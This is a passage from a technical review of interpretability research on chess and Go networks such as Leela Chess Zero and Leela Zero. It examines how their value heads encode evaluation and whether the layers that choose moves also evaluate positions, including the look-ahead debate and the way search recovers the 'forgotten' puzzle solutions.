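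Stockfish's score is still an imperfect substitute for $v$, partly because the two use different scales. Stockfish measures an advantage in pawns, with no fixed ceiling. AlphaZero's value flattens out near 1, so the value head gives almost the same output for a ten-pawn lead as for a fifteen-pawn lead. A probe that didn't separate these two cases would lose a lot of $r^2$ on Stockfish's scale and almost none on AlphaZero's. $v$ might therefore be more readable at layer 10 than the 0.75 suggests, and its readability might keep improving over layers 11 to 20, where the curve for Stockfish's score is flat. Training the same probes on $v$, which was not among the concepts in the study, would test this.

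### Features for winning and losing in Leela's last block

A different approach is to derive the categories from the network's own activations, then check whether any of them track the value. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for BT4, a Leela transformer somewhat larger than T82, with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square.

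Their main tool is the transcoder, a wide and simple network that learns to imitate one feed-forward step. The individual units of the original step are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces them with many more units, of which only a few are active at once:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

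Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward step for one square, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ approximates what the step returns. The list $\mathbf{z}$ has 16,384 entries, called features. The Top-$K$ operation keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero, so $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is a sum of at most 30 fixed vectors plus a constant. A researcher can look up the positions in which a given feature is active and try to say what they have in common. Three chess players rated consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the transcoder features an average of 4.15 and the network's original units 2.05.

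Across the layers, the transcoders and a matching set of sparse replacements for the attention steps account for at least 60% of the variance in the outputs they imitate. The variance they miss could include part of the evaluation.

Two of the features in layer 14 follow the predicted value. One is active on every square of the board when the value is above 0.8, so when the side to move is close to winning. The other is active on every square when the value is below -0.8. Lin and colleagues checked both rules against a sample of positions:

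| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High value (above 0.8) | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value (below -0.8) | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the squares covered by the rule on which the feature is active. The precision figures are well above chance, which can't be much more than half for either rule. This is because the turn alternates, so when one player is winning, the value is above 0.8 on that player's moves and below -0.8 on the opponent's. The high-value feature has low recall, missing more than half of the squares its rule covers. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall in general to feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one broad idea among several narrower features. For example, there may be separate features for winning by attack and winning by extra material.

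Lin and colleagues number the 15 layers from 0, so layer 14 is the last block. The feed-forward step is the second half of a block, so these features belong to the final computation before the heads. Some trace of the value should be readable there, since the value head depends on the output of that computation. The more useful finding is that the same assessment is repeated on all 64 squares. That would suit a value head that does little more than process or average the squares' vectors.

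Other features in the same block mark the squares that the top move starts from (88.0% precision) and goes to (99.2%). A single feed-forward step at the end of the trunk therefore writes both kinds of information, but the transcoder represents them with different features. This is about as close as these results come to showing a separate evaluator inside the shared layers.

Both features respond to nearly decided positions, and neither distinguishes a value of 0.1 from one of 0.3, the range where most of the difficult judgements in chess lie. The published list is only a selection of features, so earlier layers may contain value features even though the list includes none from them. The evidence for these two features is that their activations match predicted values. Lin and colleagues measured causal effects on move probabilities and on other features to trace the pathways behind individual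 moves. Their case studies don't show what happens to the win, draw and loss probabilities when the high-value feature is switched off.

### Checkerboards in a Go network

Another way to study the value output is to read the value head's weights, which determine exactly which patterns in the trunk's output raise or lower the value. Haoxing Du did this for Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). The network has 40 residual blocks and 256 channels, each a grid with one number for each of the 361 points on the board.

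Leela Zero's value head first combines the 256 channels into a single number per point. Du calls the result the value board. A second layer turns the value board into 256 units, and a third takes a weighted sum of them to produce the value before the final tanh. Of these units, 6 push the value up, 49 push it down, and the other 201 have almost no effect because their weights are practically zero.

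In the weights, the units that raise the value draw on points of the value board arranged like the squares of one colour on a checkerboard, and the units that lower it draw on a similar pattern shifted by one column. Whether a point counts for or against the player therefore depends on its place in the pattern as well as on what is happening there in the game. The network seems to use the board-shaped grid to store an evaluation of the whole position, rather than the map of territory a Go player might expect, with each point marked by its likely owner.

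Nobody designed this arrangement, and Du could not explain it. Checkerboard patterns are a known side effect of networks that skip points or pool neighbouring ones, but Leela Zero does neither. The network also stores another global quantity, the appeal of passing, in an unexpected place, along the top edge of the board. From this reading of the policy head, Du predicted that four rotated copies of one position, which are equivalent in Go, would get different probabilities for passing. One copy did get two to three times the probability of the others. Du's study did not test the value patterns in a comparable way, but the correct prediction about passing makes it more credible that the weights of these small heads can be read directly.

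The value is also spread across more channels than the choice of move. In Leela Zero, channel 166 alone looks much like the final move preferences, but no single channel resembles the value that closely. All 256 channels in the trunk contribute to the value board, the 361 numbers just inside the value head through which the whole evaluation passes.

Du found at least one ingredient of good judgement much earlier in the network: whether a ladder works. A ladder is a sequence of forced moves that runs diagonally across the board and captures the fleeing stones, unless a friendly stone further along, a ladder breaker, rescues them. On 50 pairs of boards, Leela Zero's policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied only channel 118, in only the first five layers, from the boards with a breaker into the runs without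 one, which produced 79.9% of the full effect (measured in log probability). The network has mostly computed whether the ladder works by about the earliest layer at which information can travel between the stones involved. The experiment measured the probability of a move, so it is unknown whether channel 118 also changes the predicted result.

A reader commenting on Du's article had examined a smaller Go network trained only to predict human players' moves, without game results or scores. The commenter found activations that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory. If this is typical, some of the information the value head uses could come from learning to choose moves, even without a value target.

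### The readout that is missing

These results show what the value resembles and how the last layers store it, but much less about how it develops from layer to layer. The natural way to study that is a layer-by-layer readout, but the two detailed readouts for these networks, Du's for Leela Zero and Sandmann and colleagues' for T82, both use the policy head. Ablation studies also tend to measure the policy output. Sandmann and colleagues measured the log-odds of the correct move, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* measures the effect of removing an attention head by the change in one move's score.

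A matching study of the value would need few new tools. One could use Sandmann and colleagues' method of silencing the later layers to stop T82 at the input and after each of its 15 layers, then pass the activations to the value head. This would give 16 successive estimates of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for each position. Comparing them with the final estimate would show at which layer the value settles, and comparing them with actual game results or a deep Stockfish search would show at which layer it becomes accurate. These could happen at different layers. For example, a layer-8 value might predict results quite well and still differ from the final value in a consistent way.

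The main technical danger is bias. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in language models, this kind of readout systematically favours certain outputs compared with the final layer. A modest bias may do limited harm when there are tens of thousands of possible words, but it could ruin the measurement when there are only three possible results. Suppose the readout at layer 6 gave a 60% chance of a draw in a position that the full network evaluates as winning. The network might not yet have computed the win by that layer, or the value head might predict a draw from any layer-6 activations. Checking the readout's average over many positions would help, because a readout that predicts draws everywhere gives no information about any particular position.

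The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation step for each layer, so that its readout matches the final output as closely as possible. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this training penalises real disagreements between an intermediate layer and the final one, which were what they wanted to study. For the value, one could avoid this problem by training the translation on game results instead of the network's final answer, so that the training would not reward an early layer merely for agreeing with the last one. The readout would then be a kind of probe and would need the usual controls for probes.

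The same runs could record how removing each layer's attention or feed-forward step changes both the value and the move probabilities. Lin and colleagues' two features would make a good first target in BT4. If setting the high-value feature to zero lowered the predicted chance of winning in won positions but barely changed the move probabilities, that would be evidence that the feature serves evaluation in particular. If the preferred moves also changed, the policy head would be using the same evaluation.

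## Do the layers that choose a move also evaluate it?

Choosing a good chess move requires some judgement of where it leads, so experiments on how Leela chooses moves also give indirect evidence about evaluation. They suggest that the trunk computes future moves and assesses risks before selecting a move. Only one set of experiments also measured the value head, whose output depended on much of the same information. The experiments don't show that the same computation produces both the risk assessment and the position value.

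### Future moves inside a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether T82 represents later moves of a line within a single forward pass, without search. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should represent that third move while it is still choosing the first.

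They started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess and dropped those that a much weaker Leela network could solve. They then kept only the puzzles where T82 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least one half, which left about 22,500. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the correct move but barely affects the weak network's output. They then patched in the copy's activations, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log-odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

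The altered square matters most in the early layers and the first move's landing square matters most in the late layers, as expected from the architecture. But in the middle layers, the third move's landing square stands out. At layer 10 (T82's layers run from 0 to 14), patching that square lowers the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 other squares lowers the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

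The policy head scores a move using only its start and landing squares, so information about the third move has to reach the first move's squares to affect its score. Attention head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) seems to move much of this information. One entry in its attention table carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together has a much smaller effect.

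Another 78 of the network's 360 heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that match the piece making the third move and cut the links that carry information out of its landing square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. These heads seem to help work out what the piece would do after landing there, which is close to judging the move.

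A probe on the activations after layer 12 can also predict the square where the player's next move, two turns ahead, will land. It is 92% accurate, against 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. This high accuracy depends on the choice of puzzles, which all have forcing lines that Leela solves. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and most of the effects are weaker in the rest. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

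### Longer lines and second candidates

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move has a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because a probe only rarely identifies its landing square, though more often than on an untrained network.

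A later move matters a lot when the opponent captures on the square where a piece has just landed and the follow-up goes to a different square. It matters little when the opponent's reply and the follow-up land on the same square. The head L12H12 appears to respond to the first pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or later in the line, so it looks like a general mechanism rather than one tied to the next move. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in mate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in lines that don't, so some of the components that choose moves are sensitive to how the line ends.

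Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares one line with another, using 609 positions with two good first moves that each get about half of the probability. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that the network represents the third move of both lines and that each third move supports its own line's first move. But it doesn't show that the network compares the lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening one of two equal candidates raises the probability of the other even if the network assesses each separately.

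### The dispute over search

Jenner's post distinguishes look-ahead, which is representing later moves in a line, from search, which also involves comparing different lines. The paper claims only look-ahead. A critic writing as p.b. doubted even that claim, first in the comments and then in a separate post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

The critic instead proposes that Leela recognises patterns several moves long. It would have learned in training that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, and that it fails when a black bishop can drop back to block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would damage its output in the same way. The difference would show only in unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure should still work and a stored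 pattern should not.

To test this, p.b. took composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela's top move was correct in slightly more than half. If it had found those moves by recognizing the mate, its value head should have given a high win probability. The average was only around 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and around 30% for those it missed. Longer mates were also easier for it than shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a program that calculates.

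Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle the weak network could solve. Jenner also sees no sharp line between recognising patterns and looking ahead, and places Leela somewhere between the two, with most of its weights probably storing patterns. Cruz likewise says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

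I think the reply successfully defends the paper, whose claim covers only a narrow set of puzzles. The critic's numbers still matter for evaluation, because they show that Leela can choose a winning move without its value head scoring the position as a win.

The critic also proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but removing one tactical theme from the mate-prediction examples only. If the network predicts mates by following its own moves to the end of the line, it should still predict mates with that theme. Jenner thought this result plausible if both outputs are simple heads on a shared trunk, and less likely the more separate computation each output has.

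### Strength by layer

The layer-by-layer readout shows when a usable choice of move appears. Sandmann and colleagues stopped T82 at the input and after each layer, used the policy head's top-ranked move, and had the resulting 16 players play one another from 200 openings. They calibrated the strength scale with a Leela network of known strength.

| Readout after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
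| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Layers 6 to 10 add only 89 points, while the last three layers add about 1,150. The middle layers can still do useful work. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square is most important at around layers 10 and 11, before L12H12 moves that information to where the policy head can use it.

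The middle layers' move probabilities are about as concentrated as the final ones, but their ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until layer 12. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook. At the input, the policy head ranks queen moves highest. In the next few layers, the top moves are mostly captures. Layer 6 ranks the knight sacrifice first, but layers 9 and 10 rank a queen check first, which loses the queen. Layer 12 gives 52% to a rook move, and the full network gives 88% to the sacrifice. The network seems to switch between candidate moves rather than gradually raise the probability of one.

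### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

In forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This excludes puzzles in which Leela couldn't have followed up its first move.

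With so many intermediate readouts, some should show the right move by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square still matters in the middle layers, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. One test used forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the solution ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the key entry in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the other entries were cut. Look-ahead therefore seems necessary for a sizeable minority of these intermediate solutions. The true share may be higher, since the information can take other routes.

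In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still ranked first after the last attention step. Only one feed-forward step remains in the trunk after that, so in most cases that step lowers the solution's rank.

Of Leela's forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and almost half of the lines end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Jenner's post described a hypothetical network that follows one promising line and falls back on a "safe" alternative if the line looks bad. Leela seems to do something similar in these puzzles, although the line it rejects is good.

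### From attack to safety

To measure this caution, Sandmann and colleagues used their move preferences for Stockfish's concepts. The score for concept $c$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move in the readout at layer $\ell$. In a made-up example, an attacking move raises the player's threats by 60 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises them by 10. A layer that gives the attacking move 70% and the quiet move 30% scores 45. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, the score falls to 20.

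Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

The shift could reflect a learned preference for safety in the late layers, but it could also be partly a by-product of better play. The late layers choose far better moves, and strong players leave fewer pieces hanging and walk into fewer attacks than a player rated 1,000 does. The concepts also come from Stockfish and describe only the position one move later, so they miss threats that take three moves to carry out.

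Steering gives stronger evidence that caution causes the errors. Sandmann and colleagues calculated how small changes in a layer's activations would alter the full network's preference for a concept. They averaged the results over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one direction of 768 numbers for each concept and layer. They then scaled this direction to a fraction of the layer's typical activation size and added it to every square's vector, or subtracted it to push the preference the other way.

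The best setting, at layer 13, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

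This steering may work partly by making Leela play more captures and checks, which are often the answer in puzzles. The researchers tested how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves, and found that concepts that separate them well tend to steer better. But three of the four safety-related concepts (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the enemy king) improved the results by more than this tendency would predict. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, barely did.

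Puzzles are also designed to have a winning move, often a sacrifice, so they favor bold play. The same caution may well be right in most ordinary games.

The layer where steering works best doesn't show where the network evaluates risk. Steering Leela toward exposing the enemy king at layer 2 gives a solve rate of 92.1%, almost as high as the best setting at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovers, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appears only in the final layer, twelve layers later. Steering at layer 2 therefore works mostly by weakening the final layer's effect.

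### Separate routes for separate moves

If the trunk had a common evaluator that scored each candidate move in turn, the computations behind two moves should overlap. Lin and colleagues measured this overlap in BT4, using the sparse features from their replacement layers. For each move, they switched off one active feature at a time, recorded the change in the move's probability, and kept the 100 most influential features. They compared the sets for the network's top two moves by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set.

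The average overlap was 7.05%, so two sets of 100 features share roughly 13. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features on the same route affected one another much more than those on different routes did.

These results are evidence against a large shared block that scores every move, at least among the features that matter most for the choice. They don't rule out a single evaluation method that the network applies at many squares in parallel. Lin and colleagues label features by square as well as by type, so the same computation on two squares could look like two different ones. In the late layers, the influential features are also concentrated on each move's start and landing squares. The policy head reads a move from those squares, so the features for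 different moves would be somewhat separate however the network evaluated its options.

In one of their examples of such a judgement, White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a different queen capture. Some features on the network's route to the mating move encode that White's bishop also attacks h7, and another marks the squares that Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied that rook feature onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

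The network seems to underrate the mating move because of White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. The move gets 91.7% with the pawn off the board, and 90.6% with the pawn in place but only the feature that detects it switched off. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues the pawn's role in protecting the queen on h3 and shielding the king, and so favors the mating move less.

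The pawn clearly matters, but the explanation of why is less clear. The researchers also intervened on the later features that are supposed to carry its effect. Suppressing the feature that tracks whether the queen is protected raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. Moving a danger signal from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by about 3 points. Detecting the pawn accounts for a swing of more than 60 points, so most of that effect must come through pathways that the explanation leaves out.

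### The same experiments at the value head

Judgements about mating threats, the safety of a queen and the risk of a sacrifice seem to occur along the routes that determine the move. They count as evaluation in the sense of position value only if the value head uses them. The steering results and the BT4 routes don't show whether it does, because both experiments measured only effects on move choice. The final feed-forward step might write a danger signal that both heads use, or it might only adjust the scores of particular moves. The value head usually rates the position after a forgotten solution above the position after Leela's own choice, but it does so in separate passes on those later positions.

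In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the value head's win probability instead of the probability of the correct move. The results were broadly the same. The third move's landing square matters in the middle layers, and the heads that follow piece movements matter too. L12H12 affects the win probability about as much as it affects the move, with an average drop in log-odds of 0.49.

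The puzzles partly explain the patching results. Each puzzle has a single winning move, which the corrupted copy spoils, so patching in activations from that copy should also lower the win probability. The attention ablation avoids this problem because it uses no corrupted board. Its result is also more surprising, because the value head reads all 64 squares, so information about the third move doesn't have to reach the first move's square to affect the value. Cutting that link still lowers the win probability, so the last layers probably combine information about the two moves into something that both heads use. This is the best evidence so far that T82 uses some of the same computation to choose moves and evaluate positions, at least in tactical puzzles.

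One difference was that L14H3, a head in the last layer, had a large effect on the win probability but did not stand out in the tests on move choice. It could help compute the evaluation or only gather a finished one for the value head. Jenner and colleagues did not investigate it further. Their experiments and the steering experiments each cover one network, although Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks. Finding a head with the same role in BT4 would make it less likely that L14H3's role is an accident of one training run.

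## When the proposed move is wrong, does the value output know better?

The answer depends on which position the value head evaluates. In a forgotten puzzle, some intermediate layer of T82 ranks the correct move first, but the full network prefers another move. When the network evaluates the position after the correct move, the value head usually rates it highly. On the original puzzle position, the value head tends to be wrong when the policy head is.

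### Before and after the move

For each of their 8,648 forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues compared the position after the correct move with the position after the network's own choice. In 97.0% of them, the value head gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move. The two heads can favor different moves without contradicting each other because they had different inputs. The policy head had only the puzzle position, while the value head evaluated positions one move later, including the one where the correct move had already been played.

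The policy and value heads fail together on forgotten puzzles. Given the puzzle position, the value head's average win probability is 21.6% for forgotten puzzles and 63.0% for puzzles the network solves. For the forgotten ones, it rates a draw as most likely and a loss as more likely than a win. After the solution is played, the win probability rises to 75.6% for forgotten puzzles and 88.6% for solved ones. The gap between the two sets shrinks from 41 points to 13, so most of it has to do with finding the move rather than judging the resulting position.

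The 97.0% is a little less impressive than it sounds because the researchers kept only puzzles that T82 can finish once it is given the first move. The value head is more likely to judge the next position correctly in those puzzles.

The comparison also tests only which of two positions scores higher, so the value head can pass even when its score for one of them is far off. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The value head ranks the sacrifice far above two other rook moves, but it gives Black a 74% chance of losing after one and 63% after the other, while Stockfish rates both as about level.

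### The one-move expansion

A position's value depends on who is playing it. If a player chooses move A 30% of the time and then wins 90% of the games, and otherwise chooses move B and wins 10%, the player's overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. The Bellman equation states this for any policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V^\pi(s_m)$$

Here $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and all values are from the point of view of the player to move in $s$. Putting the network's own outputs on the right-hand side gives the one-move expansion:

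$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_m p_m\,v(s_m)$$

The policy head gives the probabilities $p_m$ in one pass, and the value head gives each $v(s_m)$ in a separate pass. If the value head had learned the exact value of the network's own policy, $\hat{V}(s)$ would equal the direct reading $v(s)$. The training loss doesn't enforce this equality, so Sandmann and colleagues could test whether it holds. The last column below is the win probability minus the loss probability.

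| Puzzles | Reading | Win | Draw | Loss | Position value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | -0.15 |
| Forgotten | Expansion | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | -0.18 |
| Solved | Direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 0.48 |
| Solved | Expansion | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 0.54 |

The direct reading and the expansion differ by only 1.4 percentage points in win probability on forgotten puzzles, and by 0.6 in loss probability on solved puzzles. The other probabilities match less well. The direct reading's draw probability is 6 to 8 points higher than the expansion's, and its win probability on solved puzzles is 7 points lower. The resulting position values are still close.

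The expansion also explains the 21.6%. In forgotten puzzles, the policy head gives the solution an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head gives a 75.7% chance of winning after it. The solution therefore contributes 12.8 of the expansion's 23.0 points. Most of the rest comes from moves Stockfish rates as level or slightly better for the player. Moves Stockfish rates as losing get 27.0% of the policy's probability but contribute less than one point. The value head's low win probability for the puzzle is therefore consistent with its high one after the solution, because the policy usually doesn't play the solution.

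But the value head trained on games between players that searched, not on games in which the raw policy chose the moves. The search experiments below show that a searching player almost always finds the solution, and the training search gives it 93.1% of the visits on average. If the value head accounted for this search, it would give forgotten puzzles a win probability of at least 0.931 × 75.6%, or about 70%, though this estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages. The direct reading of 21.6% is close to what we would expect if the raw policy chose the next move. The policy and value outputs therefore both fall well short of what search would find, and by similar amounts.

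### One puzzle worked by hand

Averages can match while single positions don't. In a Lichess puzzle with the identifier 1Egyn, White wins by giving up the queen for a piece on c8, which leads to mate on the back rank. The policy head gives this capture 28.66%. It gives 63.67% to a different queen capture, on a7, which loses. The value head puts White's chance of winning at 100% after the first capture and 0.3% after the second. The other 36 legal moves share the remaining 7.67% of the probability, and White's chance of winning after each of them is close to zero. The expansion is therefore

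$$0.2866 \times 1.000 + 0.6367 \times 0.003 + 0.0767 \times 0 \approx 0.289$$

The value head directly estimates a 12.3% chance of winning the puzzle position, less than half the expansion's estimate. It puts the chance of losing at 82.3%, compared with about 71% from the expansion. The policy head gives the winning capture substantial probability, but the value head's output only partly reflects this.

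Sandmann and colleagues published the move probabilities and values for five other forgotten puzzles, so the same sum is possible for each:

| Solution | Policy's probability | Win after solution | Expansion (win) | Direct reading (win) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on c8 (1Egyn) | 28.7% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 12.3% |
| Queen takes on f1 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Rook takes on g7 | 31.6% | 99.5% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
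| Pawn to g5 | 11.2% | 98.3% | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| Rook takes on g4 | 12.1% | 97.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Queen takes on b1 | 36.0% | 99.3% | 35.8% | 8.3% |

The direct reading is lower in all six puzzles, by 5 to 28 points. These puzzles don't show how often such gaps occur, because the researchers picked them as illustrations. They are also unusually clear-cut, since the win probability after the solution is at least 97.9% in each, compared with an average of 75.6% for the whole set.

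An average gap of 1.4 points could arise either because the two readings match in nearly every puzzle or because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Anyone with the network could distinguish these cases by computing the average gap, ignoring its sign. The six examples show only that the value head's output isn't simply the average that the policy implies.

### How the search recovers the solution

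Since the value head does well one move later, a search that tries the correct move should soon correct the policy's mistake. In 1Egyn, suppose the search has visited each of the two queen captures once, and take $c = 1$ in the search rule. The capture on c8 has an average value of 1.00 and an exploration term of 0.287 × √2 / 2, or 0.20, for a score of 1.20. The capture on a7 has an average value of -0.99 and an exploration term of 0.45, for a score of -0.54. The difference in value outweighs the policy's preference for the losing capture, so the next visits go to the winning one.

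Sandmann and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first ran the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, with its original settings. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. It gave the solution 93.1% of the visits on average, and the solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training search treats every untried move in the starting position as a certain win until it has evaluated it once, so in practice a low policy probability can't keep it from trying the solution.

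The result also rules out the explanation that puzzles are forgotten because the training target rewards the wrong move. The policy head learns to match visit shares, and here those shares strongly favour the solution. But such positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalise from others.

The second test used Leela's normal playing settings, which don't guarantee that every move gets a visit. The researchers compared the ordinary network with a hybrid whose policy head reads layer 13, the second-to-last layer, while its value head still reads the final layer. The table shows how often each version plays the correct first move in forgotten puzzles.

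| Search budget (nodes) | Policy from final layer | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a budget of one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the first row follows from how the researchers defined a forgotten puzzle. In the other rows, the last layer makes recovery take more nodes. With eight nodes, the hybrid solves 75.3%, and the ordinary network needs between 8 and 32 nodes to do as well. On solved puzzles, the last layer helps. The hybrid finds only 76.7% of the moves with one node, but 98.6% with eight.

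Both versions use the same value output, so this experiment isolates the policy's contribution to the delay. Testing whether the last layer also harms the value would require feeding layer 13 to the value head as well.

The failures show how much the recovery depends on the value head. The training search missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, or 0.6%. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search gave it few visits. More generally, Jenner and colleagues note that trying every legal move and comparing the resulting values gives stronger play than the policy head alone.

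### Conflict in smaller games

A study of smaller games found much more disagreement between the policy and value outputs. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. The correct result of every position in these games is known, so the researchers could check the value output against that result as well as against the policy.

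Researchers evaluated every legal position in tic-tac-toe. AlphaZero with search soon learned to play the game perfectly, but the squared error of its value output was above 3 in about 4% of positions. The maximum is 4, which means predicting a certain loss in a won position, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

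To measure such conflicts, the researchers turned the values of the positions after each move into a second set of move probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

The values have to be from the mover's side for this to make sense. They then calculated how far the search's choices $\pi_p$, based on visit counts, diverge from these probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

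This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes picks its move from $\pi_v$ instead of from the visit counts, which is meant to make the policy and value outputs agree. The program also makes rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies of each position, and adds to the training data the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's.

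In tic-tac-toe, the remedy halved the divergence, and the share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell to 0.6%. For the larger games, the researchers looked for difficult positions by making a trained AlphaZero play the moves its search ranked lowest. They kept endgame positions where the value's squared error exceeded 1.

| Game | Positions | Squared value error, before and after the remedy | Divergence, before and after |
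|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.975 → 0.425 |

The remedy clearly improves the value output, at least on these positions. The "before" figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the positions for their large errors.

### Game, training or measure?

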